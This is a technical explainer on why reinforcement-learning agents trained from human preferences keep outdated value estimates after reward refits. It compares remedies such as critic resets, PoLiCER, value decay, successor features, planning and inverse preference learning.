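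When the walker first learned to walk, it had to find a stride by trial and error before the critic could learn a stride's value. After a reset it can skip that search, because the buffer already holds thousands of strides. The new critic trains on them, along with the falls and the standing still, from its first batch, so only the fitting has to be repeated.

Nikishin and colleagues took the buffer from the agent that had failed with nine updates per step and gave it to an identical agent with new random weights. The second agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance, so the data had been good enough and the first agent's networks had failed to learn from it. When they periodically emptied the buffer, performance was much worse. They suggest that the buffer works as a model of the world, which the agent keeps while it forgets its behavior.

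In preference-based learning, resetting the critic works only if the replay buffer is relabeled too, because a new critic trained on stale labels would learn their average, just as the old one did.

The recovery took few environment steps but many gradient steps. On Cheetah-run, the agent returned to its previous level within a few thousand environment steps, making 32 updates per step. If it took 3,000 steps, it made 96,000 updates. A PEBBLE agent making one update per step would need 96,000 environment steps to match that, almost five times the interval between sessions on Walker. On Meta-world, where sessions come every 2,400 steps, an agent that reset its critic at every session would never finish recovering.

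The reset critic also starts with a large error, but most of that error is the same in every state and so does little harm to the policy. Still, a reset makes more sense after a refit that reverses the ranking of behaviors than after one that adjusts the rewards slightly.

### The cost during feedback

While a reset agent recovers, its clips show poor behavior, and a rater who compares them uses labels on mistakes the agent had already stopped making before the reset. Nikishin and colleagues mention two ways to reduce the drop in performance: train the new networks on the buffer before the agent acts again, or choose actions from a mixture of the old and new agents for a while. The second works well for a rater because the old policy can keep producing reasonable walks while the new one learns.

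If the critic is reset but the policy is kept, the policy trains on the outputs of a random network. A project page titled *policy degradation* shows the risk with a robot arm that had already learned to stack a red cube on a green one. After 100 gradient steps with a randomly initialized critic, its movements began to deviate from the original ones. The task gives a reward only for success, so an arm that can no longer stack the cubes gets no reward to relearn from. A reward model fitted to preferences scores every step, which should make recovery easier, but Cheng and colleagues also blamed a new critic for the walker's fall in performance at the first relabeling. An implementer can avoid this by holding the policy fixed until the new critic's estimates settle.

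Resetting after the last feedback session can avoid much of the disruption that a reset causes. On the schedule that Nikishin and colleagues used, the first reset would come at step 200,000, shortly after the walker's last feedback session at step 190,000. By then the reward model no longer changes and raters no longer need clips. That reset would clear whatever value remained from all the earlier reward models, and Nikishin and colleagues found that even a single reset sometimes improved performance. But it would come too late to help the agent during the feedback phase, when better behavior could have led to better comparisons.

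### Resetting the reward model as well

A new critic learns from the current labels, so it will learn any mistakes in them, like the critic it replaced.

Heo and colleagues address this in PoLiCER, their 2026 method, by resetting the reward model together with its Q-function. The method starts from the query problem. Like Hu and colleagues, they argue that many queries show outdated behavior, but they select segments by how likely the current policy is to produce them, not by age. The likelihood of a segment's actions under the policy π is the product of their probabilities, or in logarithms

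log π(a₀|s₀) + log π(a₁|s₁) + …

This measure depends on how likely the current policy is to act as it does in the segment, so an old segment can score well and a recent one can score badly. If the latest update made the walker stop shuffling, clips of shuffling from a few episodes ago would count as unlikely, though a list of the latest ten trajectories would still include them.

According to Heo and colleagues, selecting only likely segments makes the feedback cover too narrow a range of behavior, and the model overfits to early feedback and overestimates. PoLiCER therefore monitors the critic's outputs to decide when to reset the reward model and its associated Q-function, instead of resetting them on a fixed schedule. Nikishin and colleagues had suggested a similar idea as future work, in which the reset schedule responds to feedback from the learning system.

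It makes sense to reset the reward model and critic together because a reward model that starts from new random weights can learn the same preferences but settle at a different offset. A critic kept from before the reset would have to make up the difference through bootstrapping. Both networks can relearn from stored data, the reward model from the comparisons and the critic from the replay buffer. Refitting the reward model on 1,400 comparisons also takes little compute compared with retraining a critic.

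A high critic estimate may be an overestimate, or the reward model may just have a high offset. PEBBLE's rewards lie between −1 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 and ignoring the entropy bonus, any estimate above 100 must be wrong. Below that limit, the critic's output alone can't distinguish overestimation from a high offset. Comparing it with the sum of predicted rewards along a stored trajectory would help.

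Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing preference-based methods on locomotion and robot-arm tasks. To tell whether it did better because the reset removed old value, one would need to run it with the same query selection and no reset, a reset of only the critic, and a reset of both the critic and the reward model. Comparing the last two would show how much of the leftover error came from the reward model.

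### Letting old values decay

Störck and colleagues propose a gradual kind of forgetting for agents in changing environments. Their method, Space-sampled Value Decay, picks states at random from everywhere the agent could be and moves the value estimates there slightly toward a baseline b:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − η)Q(s,a) + ηb

With a decay rate η of 0.01 and a baseline of 0, an estimate that receives no other updates halves in about 69 decay steps. When the critic is a neural network, the method adds a second training loss whose target is the decayed value. For soft actor-critic, the method samples actions as well as states.

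Decay can correct the estimate that further training does not change. On path A, it moves the critic's 0.81 for the missing third step toward 0, and bootstrapping propagates the lower value back to the fork. This does not require the agent to visit the state first or the implementer to know when the reward changed.

Störck and colleagues also derive a condition for when forgetting helps. For a table entry that has received no ordinary update for some time, let S be its last known error plus the most that the correct value could have changed since, and let D be the distance between the correct value and the baseline. Their bound on the error is smallest with complete forgetting if S is larger than D, and with no forgetting if S is smaller. They use a rate in between because an agent has no access to either quantity.

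By this condition, zero is a poor baseline for the walker. If the correct value is 60 and a refit changed it by 5, S is 5 and D is 60, so keeping the old estimate is much better than forgetting it. A baseline of 57, perhaps taken from the critic's average estimate over the buffer, would reduce D to 3 and make forgetting worthwhile. The same comparison applies to a reset, which in effect moves every estimate to the output of an untrained network.

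Decay also acts on estimates that are still correct. Suppose the walker gets a reward of 0.6 at every step, so that its correct value is 60, and at each state the decay loss has a weight of κ relative to the Bellman loss. With a baseline of zero, the critic settles at

Q = r/(1 − γ + κη)

This is 54.5 with κ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, and 30 with κ = 1. The bias should be smaller where the agent spends most of its time, because Bellman updates far outnumber random decay samples there.

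### How decay performed

The experiments covered six changing environments, with ten runs in each. In three, physical properties such as a car's engine power declined. In the other three, the rewards flipped. Two of these were versions of a lunar lander with two landing pads, and the third was ChooseBox. Adding decay to DQN or soft actor-critic improved the average return during training in all six environments.

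Störck and colleagues also compared decay with the resets of Nikishin and colleagues and with a penalty that keeps weights close to their initial values. Decay earned more reward than resets in all six environments and more than the penalty in four, though the differences between these methods were small in both lunar lander environments. PPO, which trains on-policy and so has no old transitions, did best in three environments but failed to learn ChooseBox. Decay had the best average rank, just ahead of PPO, but the differences in rank weren't statistically significant.

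The comparison probably understates how well resets would work for preference-based agents. The buffers in these experiments kept rewards and outcomes from before each change, so every reset critic had to learn from outdated data. Relabeling would remove that problem. The measure also averages return over all of training, so the drop after each reset lowers the result, whereas preference-based papers usually report the final score.

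All six environments had hand-written rewards. With a learned reward, the baseline is harder to set. In the mountain-car task, where a car has to swing its way up a hill, zero was an optimistic value, so states outside the car's usual path looked attractive and the agent explored them when its old route stopped working. But preference comparisons don't determine the overall level of a learned reward. If a refit lowered all rewards from above zero to below it, a baseline of zero would go from pessimistic to optimistic, and the walker might start trying unfamiliar postures for no good reason. Normalizing the rewards or recomputing the baseline after each refit would prevent this.

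Sampling states is difficult for a body with many joints, since random joint positions and velocities may place a foot below the floor. Störck and colleagues call this the method's main practical limitation. For the walker, a simpler version could take states from the buffer and sample only the actions at random. Most gaps in the buffer are actions the walker hasn't tried in stored states, so this version would update the value estimates that relabeled data can't correct.

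### Correcting values by arithmetic

Part of a refit's effect on values needs no learning at all. Suppose a refit multiplies every reward by k and adds c. For a fixed policy, in a task whose episodes don't end early,

Q_new(s,a) = kQ_old(s,a) + c/(1 − γ)

Before overwriting the old rewards in the buffer, the implementer can fit a straight line from old rewards to new ones to get its slope k and intercept c. To correct the critic, the implementer multiplies the weights and bias of its last layer by k, then adds c/(1 − γ) to the bias. The target network needs the same change. This correction leaves out the entropy bonus, which doesn't grow with the rewards.

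This removes a uniform error in one step and also corrects the estimates for untried actions. A real refit changes the rewards for some behaviors relative to others. The straight line can't capture those changes, so the critic still has to learn them from the relabeled buffer.

### Successor features

Successor features extend the same idea from two numbers to hundreds. They require a reward that is a weighted sum of features,

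r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w

where φ(s,a) is a list of measurements, such as forward speed and torso height, and w is a list of weights. The dot multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Putting this into the definition of the Q-function gives

Q(s,a) = E[φ(s₀,a₀)·w + γφ(s₁,a₁)·w + γ²φ(s₂,a₂)·w + …]

The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum:

Q(s,a) = E[φ(s₀,a₀) + γφ(s₁,a₁) + γ²φ(s₂,a₂) + …]·w = ψ(s,a)·w

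Each entry of the successor features ψ(s,a) is the discounted total of one feature that the agent will encounter if it takes action a and then follows its policy. A network can learn ψ by bootstrapping toward φ(s,a) + γψ(s′,a′), which contains no reward. When a refit changes only w, the dot product of ψ and the new weights gives the correct new value of every action under the same policy.

In the two-path example, suppose the first feature is 1 on the last step of A and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 1 on the last step of B and 0 elsewhere. The first step of A has ψ = (0.656, 0) and the first step of B has ψ = (0, 0.656). The old weights are (1, 0) and the new ones are (0, 1). As soon as the weights change, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.656, so the agent picks B. An ordinary critic needed five sweeps to reach the same result.

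At the step before the fork, the old policy always went on to A, so the successor features ψ are (0.59, 0) and the value under the new weights is 0. An agent that went on to B would get 0.59. The weights are current, but ψ still describes where the old policy goes, so it has to be relearned as the policy changes. Keeping the successor features of several earlier policies helps if one of them went to B, because the agent can take the highest of their values. But each extra policy needs its own ψ and more training.

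PEBBLE's reward model would have to change for this to work. Each refit adjusts every layer, which changes the features, so ψ goes out of date just as a Q-function does. The implementer would have to freeze the hidden layers, remove the tanh so that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and refit only the output weights. Three networks with 256 units each in the last hidden layer provide 768 features, so the critic would predict 768 numbers for each action instead of one. Adding a constant feature of 1, whose successor feature is 100 at γ = 0.99, would account for any constant offset in the reward.

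Freezing the hidden layers also limits what the reward model can learn from later comparisons. If the early clips contained nothing like a stride, the features may not distinguish a clean stride from a lurch, and then no choice of weights can reward one above the other. Training the features on every transition in the buffer, as Metcalf and colleagues did with REED, might reduce this problem. Freezing the layers later would also help, but the successor features would be stale until then.

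### Planning with a learned model

A planning agent can work out the consequences of a new reward when it chooses an action. It needs a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. That network learns from s, a and s′, which remain valid when the reward changes. The agent simulates many action sequences with the dynamics model, scores the simulated steps with the current reward model, and takes the first action of the best sequence. It then plans again from the next state.

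At the fork, a planner that looks five steps ahead finds B immediately after the refit. A longer task forces a choice about what lies beyond the last simulated step. Many planners add a critic's estimate there, so that a sequence of H steps scores

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H)

The last term of the planner's score can bring back value learned from old rewards. With H = 20 and γ = 0.99, a uniform error in V still contributes 82% of its size to the score. Dropping the term removes the old value, but the score then covers only the first 20 steps, which carry 18% of the total weight in the discounted sum. Twenty steps may be enough for choosing the next step of a gait, but may not be enough for a task whose reward comes at the end.

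Planning also uses far more computation per action than a trained policy network, which needs only one pass. Simulating 500 sequences of 20 steps takes 10,000 predictions from the dynamics model and 10,000 from the reward model. Over the 20,000 steps between Walker sessions, each model makes 200 million predictions.

The search can also exploit errors in both models at once, because it picks whichever simulated future scores best. *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) proposes a conservative planner for preference data that covers behavior poorly. It works offline, where the agent can't collect new experience to expose such errors. *UBP2* (Uncertainty-Balanced Preference Planning, 2026) plans with a Bradley–Terry reward model and uses exploration to make a limited number of queries more informative. Testing whether planning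 removes value left over from the old reward would require refitting the reward partway through a run, then comparing how soon a planner and an agent whose critic was trained on relabeled rewards change their behavior.

### Fitting the Q-function to preferences

Inverse preference learning (IPL) drops the reward model. It uses the Bellman equation backward: since a Q-function equals the reward plus the discounted value of what follows, any Q-function implies a reward,

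r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the policy's expected value in the next state. (If the outcome is random, the formula averages over next states.) IPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the Q-function on the comparisons with the usual cross-entropy loss. The buffer then contains no predicted rewards and needs no relabeling.

The Q-function's weights still carry over from one set of comparisons to the next, and what happens to the old value depends on which clips the rater compares. Suppose the rater compares only the last steps of the two paths and now prefers B. Training might lower the estimate for the fifth step of A from 1 to 0. The fourth step's estimate is still 0.9, so its implied reward rises from 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0 = 0.9. The old value is now a false reward one step earlier. IPL also penalizes large implied rewards on stored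 transitions, which lowers the fourth step's estimate and moves the false reward to the third. The correction moves back along the path, much as it does in a relabeled critic.

A comparison of the complete paths acts faster. The implied rewards along A add up to

Q₁ + 0.1(Q₂ + Q₃ + Q₄ + Q₅)

because each later estimate appears once with a plus sign and once multiplied by −0.9. When the rater prefers B, the loss therefore pushes on the first step ten times as hard as on any other, and the first step is where the agent makes its choice. For the walker, a 50-step clip does the same for the action at its beginning, but a decision whose consequences lie beyond the end of the clip gets no such help.

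IPL's narrow lead over STAR on the offline robot-arm tasks of Bai and colleagues suggests that an agent can do without a reward model. The preferences in those tasks never changed during training, so the result doesn't show how quickly IPL forgets. A separate reward model also lets an implementer compare the critic's estimate with the sum of predicted rewards along a trajectory and find out which network is wrong. IPL gives up this check because its implied rewards come from the Q-function itself and agree with it even when it is wrong.

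### The remedies compared

In every row of the table except the last, the agent has already relabeled its buffer. The last row covers a case with no reward labels. None of these remedies changes which old behaviors the buffer contains.

| Remedy | What it clears | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More critic updates | Old value wherever the buffer has the relevant transitions | Values of untried actions, reward errors | Computation, risk of overfitting early data |
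| Reset of critic and target network | All old value in the critic | Old habits in the policy, reward errors | A random critic can spoil the kept policy |
| Reset of critic, target network and policy | All old value in the agent's networks | Reward errors | A drop in performance, with poor clips for the rater |
| Reset of reward model and its Q-function (PoLiCER) | Old value and overfitting in the reward model | Mistaken or outdated comparisons | Retraining both networks, choosing when to reset |
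| Value decay | Old value in places the agent no longer visits | Part of the old value until decay finishes | Bias in correct values, a baseline to choose, states to sample |
| Rescaling the critic's output | Changes in the reward's offset and scale, at once | Changes in the ranking of behaviors | Very little, but it needs episodes that don't end early |
| Successor features | Old reward weights, at once | The old policy's future behavior, stale features if the hidden layers change | A much larger critic output, a less flexible reward model |
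| Planning with a dynamics model | Old value within the planning horizon | Old value in any critic used beyond the horizon | Many predictions per action, errors in the dynamics model |
| Inverse preference learning | Reward labels and the separate reward model | Old value that the new clips don't cover | No independent reward against which to check the Q-function |
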